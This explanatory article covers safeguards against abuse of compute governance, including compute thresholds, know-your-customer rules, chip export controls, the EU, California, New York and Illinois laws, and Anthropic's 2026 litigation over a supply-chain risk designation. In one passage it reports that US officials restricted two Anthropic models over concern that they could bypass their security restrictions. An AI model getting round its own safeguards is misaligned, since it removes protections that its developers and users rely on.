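# Safeguards against abuse of compute governance: limits on regulators and procedures that hold them to account

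## What a compute regulator controls, and where the call for safeguards came from

In compute governance, governments use their control over computing power to observe, allocate or restrict the development and use of artificial intelligence. "Compute" means both the chips and data centres and the amount of calculation they do. A compute regulator is any public body with such powers. Depending on the law, it can make a company disclose how many AI chips it runs and where, stop a shipment of chips from leaving the country, or have a cloud provider cut off a customer. These powers are considerable because modern AI depends on compute, and some of the people who argue for them have also asked for limits on them.

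### Why regulators reach for compute

A developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people to build an AI system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave four reasons why compute is the easiest of these to regulate.

Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s (Nvidia chips for AI data centres) draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building needs permits and a large power supply. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user from it. Nobody can cut off access to a published algorithm, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is quantifiable, since an official can count chips and read their speed off a specification sheet. Finally, few firms supply it. TSMC manufactures the large majority of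 the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML makes, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

Seeing a data centre tells an official little about what runs inside it. To find out, the official needs the operator to monitor its customers and report on them, which raises privacy problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats the claim that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, but adds that the EU, the US and the UK have so far all relied on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. It also treats the concentration of chipmaking as temporary, and the opportunity this gives regulators as already shrinking.

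The properties that make compute governable also make a regulator's power over it easy to misuse. A regulator that can order suppliers to deny compute to a dangerous user can use the same kind of order against a user it merely dislikes. Where a few companies supply nearly everyone, it needs to give the order only to them.

### Units, thresholds and customer checks

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed then corresponds to FLOP per second, which describes the chip rather than the training run.

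The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs chip export controls, measures chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,840.

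A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and models above it are presumed to pose systemic risk unless their developers show otherwise. On the estimate above, GPT-4 exceeds the EU threshold but would have been below the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using such thresholds to identify models that need a closer look, because training compute is only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is.

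Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a supplier to establish who its customer is, and sometimes what the customer will do. Banks have long had to follow such rules. The 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to write one for cloud providers that rent foreigners enough compute to train a 10^26 FLOP model. Sastry and colleagues said that renting this much compute would cost at least $100 million. Their own inputs give about $100 million for a run of GPT-4's size and roughly $520 million for 10^26 FLOP, so the rule would have applied to even fewer customers than they suggested. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a KYC check under a newer American rule. A chip exporter should keep records of whether a foreign data centre asks who owns or controls its customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough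 information, the exporter has to resolve that before shipping.

### Three uses: visibility, allocation, enforcement

Sastry and colleagues sort what governments can do with compute into three uses.

Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, and reporting requirements help regulators find this out. Executive Order 14110 required companies with large computing clusters to tell the federal government where the clusters were and how much computing power each one had. A cluster counted as large if fast links joined its chips within a single data centre and it could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. Ansari takes the order as evidence that officials can run such a scheme, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company tried to deceive the government.

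Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for what. Governments do this with subsidies and export licences. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, changed how BIS licenses exports of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. Before January 2026 BIS presumed that it would refuse these applications, and now it reviews them case by case. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to users in the United States, that an independent American laboratory will test the chips, and that the buyer will screen its own remote users. Officials can still refuse an exporter that meets every condition, and much of the argument about safeguards concerns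 discretion of this kind.

Enforcement means preventing or responding to violations of the rules. Sastry and colleagues suggest a hypothetical example, a usage cap at a cloud provider. The regulator would set the total compute that a customer may use, and the provider would apply the limit in software. The provider could also withhold a large allocation until the customer submits an audit of its model, and it could restrict access at any time if there were signs of a violation. Because the provider profits from granting access, Sastry and colleagues would rather have the regulator make these decisions and the provider carry them out.

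They also discuss chips that stop working without a current licence from the regulator, but call enforcement through hardware highly speculative. Such enforcement has not come much closer since then. Drawing on earlier estimates, Ansari says it would take 18 months to four years to develop chips that meter their own use, and another four years for enough of them to reach data centres.

The three uses overlap, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Withholding chips is allocation, but a regulator can also withhold them to punish past violations or because it expects future ones. This matters for safeguards because a company that fails to get a licence may lose the same compute as one being punished, but without the notice and hearing that the punished company would expect.

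### The 2024 proposal

The call for safeguards comes from the same paper. Its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research organisation) and at several universities and institutes, and they disagreed among themselves about which uses of compute governance were desirable at all. Most of the paper sets out what compute governance could achieve. Near the end it turns to the risks, among them surveillance, leaked secrets and concentrated power, and cites critics who had raised them the year before. It then offers five guardrails:

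1. Leave small-scale compute and non-AI compute out. By the authors' estimate, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and about 0.00026% of chips of every kind.
2. Adopt practices and technologies that protect privacy, for instance by applying KYC checks only to direct buyers of large amounts of cloud compute.
3. Keep compute controls for risks that justify prevention in advance, such as harms so large that nobody could pay compensation afterwards.
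4. Review the controlled technologies and the thresholds regularly, at least once a year.
5. Attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control.

The fifth recommendation deals most directly with abuse by the regulator, but it is the least detailed. After a short preamble on why compute matters to society, it consists of three sentences and a footnote. The three sentences name three substantive limits and seven procedural safeguards. Sastry and colleagues do not explain these items, so the right-hand column below gives their ordinary meaning.

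| Safeguard | Kind | What it means for a compute regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the types of control | Substantive | The law lists the measures the regulator may impose; it may use no others |
| Limit on the information it can request | Substantive | The regulator may ask for, say, chip counts but not for customers' data |
| Limit on the entities it can cover | Substantive | Only certain companies, usually very large users or suppliers, fall under the rules |
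| Notice and comment | Procedural | The regulator publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and answers them before the rule binds anyone |
| Whistleblower protections | Procedural | Staff who report misconduct have legal protection against retaliation |
| Internal inspectors general | Procedural | An official inside government, meant to be independent of the agency's head, audits and investigates it |
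| Consumer advocates within the regulator | Procedural | Someone on the inside has the job of arguing for the people whom the rules affect |
| Judicial review | Procedural | A court can test whether the regulator acted lawfully and set its decision aside |
| Advisory boards | Procedural | Outside experts advise the regulator, usually without power to bind it |
| Public reports on activities | Procedural | The regulator regularly publishes what it has done with its powers |

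Sastry and colleagues want these safeguards in statute where possible. They do not explain why, but the fate of Executive Order 14110 is a good reason. One president created the reporting duty by executive order, and the next removed it the same way. Any safeguard that exists only in an executive order can also be revoked like this, while the power it restrained may survive under some other law.

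According to the footnote, however, the safeguards must leave some flexibility because the technology changes quickly. The footnote does not specify how much. There is a tension here with the fourth guardrail, because a threshold that needs review every year is poorly suited to a statute that a legislature may not reopen for a decade. The statute could set outer limits and let the regulator adjust the threshold within them, but how well this constrains the regulator would depend on how wide those limits are.

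Sastry and colleagues also say that their five guardrails are not an exhaustive list and that more research would be very valuable. They present the procedural measures as examples of what a domestic regime could include, and do not extend them to international bodies, although their paper also discusses an international chip registry and giving an international body a say over large training runs. The list is best read as a set of headings for drafters, because it does not rank the safeguards or provide a test for whether any of them works.

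### Why a regime needs both kinds

Substantive limits restrict what a regulator may do at all, while procedural safeguards govern how it must act or who may check its actions afterwards. In a hypothetical case, a small AI company publishes research that embarrasses the government, and the regulator wants to cap the company's use of rented compute.

Suppose first that the law sets a firm substantive limit that lets the regulator cap only customers who train models above 10^26 FLOP, but contains no procedural safeguards. The company is far below that threshold. The regulator adds up two years of the company's unrelated small jobs, calls them a single training run, and confidentially orders the cloud provider to apply the cap. The order is illegal, but the company has no way to enforce the limit, because the regulator never had to publish its method of counting, no court can hear a complaint,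 and no inspector can examine the file.

In the reverse case, the regulator must consult the public, give reasons and defend its decisions in court, but the law lets it restrict any use of compute that it considers contrary to the public interest. It publishes a draft rule that covers the company, responds to the comments and imposes the cap. The company appeals. The judge finds that the regulator followed the required steps and stayed within its powers, which are so broad that they allow almost any restriction. The company loses the appeal and still has no compute.

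The counting trick in the first version is plausible, since any threshold needs a rule on what to add together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies with several sites to work out whether a new American rule might treat their "linked data centers" as one.

### Who holds these powers at the end of 2026

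In the United States the main compute regulator is BIS, which licenses chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required a licence to supply chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, which ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* equates to about 760 H100s. BIS issued this rule, but according to its press release (BIS, 2026) the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, and providers of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have their own laws for developers of the most advanced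 models, but of these authorities only BIS decides who gets chips.

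## Choosing which abuses to guard against

Sastry and colleagues list ten safeguards but do not say which misuse each one should stop. A drafter has to decide that first, because a safeguard against spying does nothing about bribery. The nine abuses below come partly from Sastry and colleagues, who discuss surveillance, leaks, capture and concentrated power, and partly from asking what a dishonest or careless official could do with each of a compute regulator's powers. Most of them are inferred from incentives rather than drawn from recorded instances.

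### Abuses of information

Surveillance of users would need little new technology. Cloud providers already record which chips a customer rents, for how long, how the chips connect to each other and how much power they draw, for billing and fraud detection. Ansari reports that classifiers using power, bandwidth and chip-usage data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, though researchers have not systematically tested them against users who try to disguise their work. A KYC file adds the customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. An official who can demand both the provider's records and the KYC file can tell fairly well who is building what. Signs of misuse would include requests for information on named customers instead of totals, requests about customers far below the threshold, and requests for code and data that no compute rule needs. Somebody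 other than the official therefore has to see the requests to notice these signs.

The same power to demand information can also lead to leaks of trade secrets and security details, even without bad intent. AI developers often keep the amount of compute behind a model secret, sometimes from most of their own staff. Sastry and colleagues point out that a rival who learned the figure could work out the cost of matching the model. Cloud providers also disclose little about where their large data centres are and how they run. A regulator that collects all this information holds records worth more to a thief than any single company's. Leaks are hard to detect because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a company whose rival catches up cannot easily tell whether the rival saw the file, hired an engineer or solved the problem alone.

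Rules that make cloud firms check their customers also give those firms more information and a legal reason to cut customers off. Customers already want assurance that their provider is not stealing their intellectual property, and some providers, including Google, build AI models that compete with their customers' models. A provider could ask for more information than the rule requires, or close a rival's account and blame the regulation. A refusal that cites the law but matches no order from the regulator would be a sign of such abuse. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote that compute providers did not seem to be using their position for political or ideological purposes, though they might in future. That statement does not cover commercial purposes, for which providers have a more obvious motive.

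### Abuses in decisions about one company

An official who can refuse a licence can demand something in return for granting it, such as money, a stake in the company or a factory in a place the official favours. The payments that the US government has attached to some chip export licences raise the question of whether this is happening. The best sign of such extraction is a condition unrelated to the risk the licence is supposed to control. The abuse may stay hidden for a long time, because the company has received its chips and does not want to annoy the regulator.

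A regulator can abuse its power to grant waivers by excusing a favoured company from a rule it enforces on everyone else. A sensible regime needs this power because no drafter foresees every case. A single waiver looks harmless, and only someone who can see all the decisions will notice that similar applicants are getting different answers. The favoured company will not complain, and its rivals may never hear about the waiver.

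Punishment of critics relies on the power to deny or withdraw compute. It is hard to distinguish from ordinary enforcement because a company that criticises the government may also have broken a rule. A reviewer should be suspicious if the penalty comes soon after the criticism, if it is much wider than the risk justifies, if officials wrote down their reasons only after deciding, or if they treated quieter companies that pose the same risk more gently. All four signs came up in Anthropic's litigation against the US government in 2026.

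### Abuses of the rules and of the power as a whole

Large firms can capture a regulator by influencing the thresholds and conditions it writes. They know more about the technology than the officials do and have the resources to keep explaining it. The regulator might then impose duties that established firms already meet and newcomers cannot, or adopt a definition that happens to leave out one firm's product. Capture can also prevent a rule from being written at all. Regulators cannot simply avoid industry advice, because much of the expertise is in industry. Five of the nineteen people who wrote the 2024 paper, for example, gave OpenAI as an affiliation, though that does not make their proposals wrong.

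Officials can deliberately extend a system beyond its original purpose, for example by using a customer register built for AI safety to investigate taxes or immigration. A system's reach can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. Sastry and colleagues consider the objection that a KYC threshold that is high today will eventually cover much of the industry as companies use more compute. Ansari cites a doubling time of about six months for the training compute of frontier systems. At that pace, a company that now uses a sixteenth of the threshold would reach it in about two years, after four doublings.

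Better algorithms create a different pressure to expand regulation, because they let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute. If developers also learned to train large models on linked gaming chips, a regulator would have to extend its rules to consumer hardware to keep control. Sastry and colleagues would have governments rely more on other tools at that point, but a regulator may prefer to ask for more power. Orders sent to people outside the law's stated purpose would be evidence of this kind of growth.

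Control over a vital resource can be concentrated before anyone misuses it. Observers can't detect this from any single decision, so they have to count how many independent bodies could deny compute to a law-abiding developer and how many could overrule those bodies. Technology can make the problem worse. For example, if a regulator could switch chips off remotely, anyone who stole its credentials might be able to as well.

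### The critics' case and the advocates' reply

Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst, and Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, both pressed this last point in 2023. Sastry and colleagues cite them for the warnings that greater official visibility into computing threatens privacy and civil liberties, and that central authority over large concentrations of compute is a serious risk in itself. They also cite Thierer for an economic objection. He holds that digital technology has produced so much growth in large part because people have mostly been able to compute without asking permission, so burdens on access to compute could be costly.

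Taken to its conclusion, the objection is that central control of compute is more dangerous than the harms it prevents. An AI system might do great harm, but a regulator's power to stop any large training run will outlast every individual system and pass to later governments, whatever their intentions. Advocates cannot answer this by stressing how powerful AI will be alone, because more powerful AI also gives more power to whoever decides who may build it. Sastry and colleagues accept much of this objection. They call compute governance a double-edged sword and cite historical work on centralised power that entrenched inequality, suppressed dissent, left rulers badly informed and led to poor economic decisions.

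Their reply is to add safeguards and keep the scope narrow, so that the rules cover only the largest users and exclude consumer devices and non-AI chips. This largely answers the privacy objection, particularly if regulators adopt ways to check compliance without seeing the underlying data. It also limits the economic cost, at least while the threshold stays well above what most companies use.

Narrow scope does much less to guard against concentrated power. The regulated chips would be a tiny share of all chips, but they are the ones that train the most capable models, so a regulator with a very narrow scope could still decide who builds those models. Narrow scope may even make it easier to target a particular company. When a rule covers five companies, an official can design a condition that looks general but hurts only one of them.

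Two other points favour the advocates. First, leaving compute alone would not disperse control, since a handful of companies that do not answer to voters already dominate the supply of AI chips and large data centres. But a regulator would leave those companies with their power and add another body that can say no and can also give them orders. Second, a law can divide the decision. Sastry and colleagues discuss giving several parties a vote or a veto over risky training runs. Each party would then need to know something about the run, which creates more opportunities for leaks, and a system with many vetoes may also block useful work. Narrow scope and safeguards are worth having because they make concentrated power harder to abuse, but they do not answer the critics' objection to the concentration itself.

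### Anthropic and the supply-chain designation

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, accused the US government of punishing it for criticism. The government had used a procurement power, which governs what federal agencies and their contractors buy. Neither statute in the case is about chips or computing power, but the dispute is relevant to compute governance because the courts had to decide whether officials were managing a risk or retaliating against a critic.

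*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the background. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

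The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, military or not. Read literally, that ban would have stopped a cloud provider with defence contracts from renting computing power to Anthropic, so a procurement power could have indirectly cut off the company's compute. Formal designations followed in early March under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each statute.

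The California court ruled on 27 August, almost entirely for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that it had denied Anthropic the process that the Fifth Amendment requires before such a penalty, and that Hegseth had violated § 3252. She drew much of her reasoning from the government's own file. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after the department deployed them. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department had also kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic when it had just called the company a threat.

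Lin left the department free to choose its suppliers. But she set aside the § 3252 designation and the ban on all business with Anthropic, and made her March injunction permanent (National Law Review, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, 2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the FASCSA designation by two to one. Section 3252 is about sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, and that Anthropic's motives did not matter. The difference in wording is important for drafters because much the same conduct fell outside section 3252's definition but inside FASCSA's broader one.

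The courts also disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic, and the difference in statutes does not explain that disagreement. Anthropic had both refused a contract term and criticised the government in public, so either could have caused the penalty. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing a term the department considered essential. The majority also found that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were sufficient process. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the act for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the ruling left contractors to accept the Secretary's demands or risk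 the designation.

The government has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, agreed that national security must not end judicial review, but objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty would be a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does not explain a ban on unrelated business. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary, asks whether the appeals court's reading would also cover a cloud provider that says it will cut off service over unpaid bills. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) observes that a law traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers can now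 apply to domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. On that reading, the case is also an example of a law being used beyond its original purpose.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The FASCSA designation remains in force in the meantime.

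It has been in force since March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it during the litigation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anthropic could keep selling to other customers while it waited, but a developer that lost its compute for six months could not train models or serve anyone, so an eventual ruling in its favour might come too late.

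The administration also used export controls, a power closer to compute governance, against Anthropic that year. In June it restricted two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. The stated concern was that the models could bypass their security restrictions. The government lifted the controls a few weeks later, after the two sides agreed on guardrails. The controls applied to models, not chips, and were separate from the designation.

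### Which safeguard catches which abuse

Anthropic could go to court because it knew what the government had done and had reason to object. Safeguards that depend on a complaint work poorly when the victim does not know about the abuse, or when everyone who knows has gained from it. The table pairs each abuse with the most promising of the ten safeguards. The last column is based on judgement about how the powers work, not on tests.

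| Abuse | Safeguard most likely to catch it | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of users | Limit on the information the regulator can request | Fairly well, if someone outside the regulator can see the requests |
| Leaks of trade secrets or security details | Limit on the information the regulator can request | Fairly well, since nobody can steal from the regulator what it never collected |
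| Abuse by cloud firms | Limit on the types of control, so that cloud firms carry out orders but make no decisions of their own | None catches it well: the safeguards bind the regulator, and the abuser is a private company |
| Favours and extraction | Internal inspector general, with whistleblower protections | None catches it well: both sides of the bargain have reasons to keep quiet |
| Waivers for friends | Public reports that list every waiver and the reasons for it | Partly: a rival can object to a published waiver but not to a secret one |
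| Punishment of critics | Judicial review | Partly: it is slow, motives are hard to prove, and a broad statute leaves the court little to enforce |
| Capture by large firms | Notice and comment | None catches it well: it can reveal what firms asked for, but large firms can also afford the most persuasive comments |
| Growth beyond the original purpose | Limit on the entities the regulator can cover | Fairly well against deliberate expansion, but poorly against a fixed threshold that more companies cross each year |
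| Concentration of control | Limits on the types of control and on the entities covered | None catches it well: the limits make the power smaller but leave it in one place |

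## Limiting who is covered

A limit on whom a regulator may cover protects those outside it only if they can tell they are outside. A start-up that has to ask the regulator whether a rule applies already depends on the regulator's goodwill, and an official who decides case by case can decide differently for a critic. Drafters therefore look for something countable to define who is covered.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires state officials to review its definitions every year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, they must consider whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will apply, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are useful, but a definition can satisfy all three and still cover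 the wrong firms, because every available measure includes some harmless firms and leaves out some dangerous ones.

### What to count

Chip type is the simplest measure, since owners know what they bought. A rule limited to AI chips for data centres leaves out phones, laptops and games consoles, but it would cover a hospital with one server of such chips, whatever the server does. Lists of chips also go out of date. Sastry and colleagues point out that a list becomes too loose when it omits a risky new product, and too strict when it includes a product that anyone can buy on the open market. A regulator can exclude owners like the hospital by setting a threshold for computing power, as BIS did with 12,000,000 TPP for rented compute.

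A threshold based on cluster size would also exempt a hospital. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10^20 operations a second, which equals about 100,000 H100s at full rated speed. But rated speed measures only what a cluster could do. A cluster just under the threshold would be exempt, yet at 30% of its rated speed it could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 39 days. A larger cluster would be covered even if it only answered users' questions all year. The duty also falls on the cluster's owner, which is often a cloud provider rather than the developer.

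Training compute is specific to a model, so it is closer to what lawmakers worry about. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a developer can estimate it before training and others can verify it afterwards, but concedes that there is no agreed way to measure it. Most estimates count only the final large training run and ignore test runs and later fine-tuning, whereas the EU counts fine-tuning and even the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A developer near a threshold could therefore be above it by one method and below it by another. Thresholds also miss small specialised models such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took less than 10^23 FLOP to train.

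A revenue threshold is easy to check because companies already keep accounts. Used alone, it would cover supermarkets and leave out a new AI laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing.

Most drafters combine measures to decide which firms a law covers. A law that joins two tests with "and" covers fewer firms than one that joins them with "or". Any numerical threshold also gives companies a reason to divide their work so that each part falls below it.

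### The lines now in law

The EU AI Act sets the lowest threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the Act still presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* states that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate compute in advance, so they can usually tell beforehand that they will pass the threshold.

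With its notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The European Commission's *Article 52* places the burden of proof on the developer. If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission rejects them and the model is still classed as posing systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the July 2025 guidelines require the developer to argue from the model's capabilities, so pointing to the company's small size would presumably not help. This right is of limited value to a small firm just over the threshold, because the firm has to produce the evidence itself and the body that judges it is the one that would regulate the firm.

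A developer that stays under 10^25 FLOP can still be covered. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* sets out the criteria, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the quality or size of the training data. This power deals with dangerous small models, but it removes the certainty that makes a numerical threshold valuable as a safeguard. A developer whose model is designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal. The Commission must also keep a public list of models with systemic risk, which at least lets outsiders notice if it designates one company's model and ignores a similar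 one.

The American state laws set a compute threshold ten times higher. In California a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other material changes. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The enacted text covers frontier developers whatever their revenue, though an analysis by the California State Assembly describes the bill as aimed at developers that meet both tests. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers have further duties, chiefly to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for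 models they use internally.

The definitions cover frontier developers only if they themselves have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. A start-up that spends a few thousand dollars adapting another company's large model therefore seems to be exempt, even if the finished product took more than 10^26 operations to train in total.

The original version of New York's law combined the compute threshold with a training cost above $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports, but the final version adopted California's definitions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, and its civil penalties clause names only large frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January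 2027 and gives a new state office power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

Illinois uses the same figures in SB 315, both in the engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*) and in the enacted law, as summarised in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the definitions materially identical to those in the other two states. Developers therefore don't have to work out separately whether each state's law covers them, but if 10^26 is the wrong threshold, all three states have made the same mistake.

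| Law | Compute line | Revenue test | Effect of passing the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Presumption of systemic risk, which the developer may try to rebut |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | $500 million | Basic duties for all; heavier duties above the revenue line |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | $500 million | As in California, with an exemption for academic research |
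| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | $500 million | As in California, with the framework duty starting in 2028 |

### What it costs to cross a line

A compute line is also a spending line, and its value in dollars moves with the price of computing. The cost of a training run is

cost = total FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $520 million under the assumptions Sastry and colleagues used. They assumed that an H100 chip can perform 990 trillion operations a second, reaches 30% of that speed in training, and costs $5.60 an hour. One chip then performs about 1.07 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run needs about 93.5 million chip-hours.

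The price is the most outdated input. In 2026, the price a developer pays depends on the supplier and the length of the contract, so the last column below uses an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. Each extra dollar in the hourly price adds about $94 million to the cost of a 10^26 run.

| Size of run | H100 hours | Cost at $5.60 an hour | Cost at an assumed $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU line) | 9.4 million | $52 million | $23 million |
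| 2 × 10^25 FLOP (estimate for GPT-4) | 18.7 million | $105 million | $47 million |
| 10^26 FLOP (state line) | 93.5 million | $520 million | $234 million |

A company with $300 million to spend on one run could buy about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the older price, which would leave it well outside the state laws. At $2.50 the same budget would buy 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and bring the company under those laws, with no change in their text. The same thing happens at the EU line of 10^25 to companies that can spend between $23 million and $52 million, a range that includes well-funded start-ups. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no university laboratory or start-up would operate at the 10^26 level. That claim is less safe when a run of that size costs $234 million, and it was never as true of 10^25.

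The calculation leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, so the true cost of a model is higher. It also leaves out growing budgets and newer chips, which may do more computation per dollar. At the doubling time of about six months that Ansari cites, a developer's training compute grows from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months.

Forecasts also suggest that fixed thresholds will cover more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today and that unnamed analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that the EU's threshold of 10^25 was an initial figure meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's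 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. These are counts of models, and one company may make a dozen, so 200 models could still mean far fewer than 200 regulated firms. Even so, thresholds chosen to cover only the leading companies will increasingly cover those behind them.

### Fifty years of a $10,000 line

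American banks have been subject to a fixed threshold for much longer. Under rules that the US Treasury issued in 1972, they must report cash transactions above $10,000. That was close to a typical family's annual income at the time, so cash payments of that size were unusual. Consumer prices have since risen roughly eightfold, so the equivalent today would be nearly $80,000. The Treasury did not tie the threshold to inflation and did not raise it for more than half a century. Banks came to file around 20 million of these reports a year, and buying a used car with cash can now lead to one.

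Congress had left the amount to the Treasury, which could therefore correct it without a new statute. The power to revise a threshold evidently does not ensure that anyone will use it. The agency that receives the reports does not pay for preparing them, and a customer whose bank files one has little reason to lobby for a change. A compute regulator would have the same weak incentive to release people from its rules.

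Compute duties are more burdensome than filing a form about a cash deposit, and they fall on far fewer organisations, which have lawyers and will complain. But a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated much faster than a fixed cash threshold. If the compute used in training runs keeps doubling every six months, it will grow eightfold in a year and a half.

### Whether compute tracks danger

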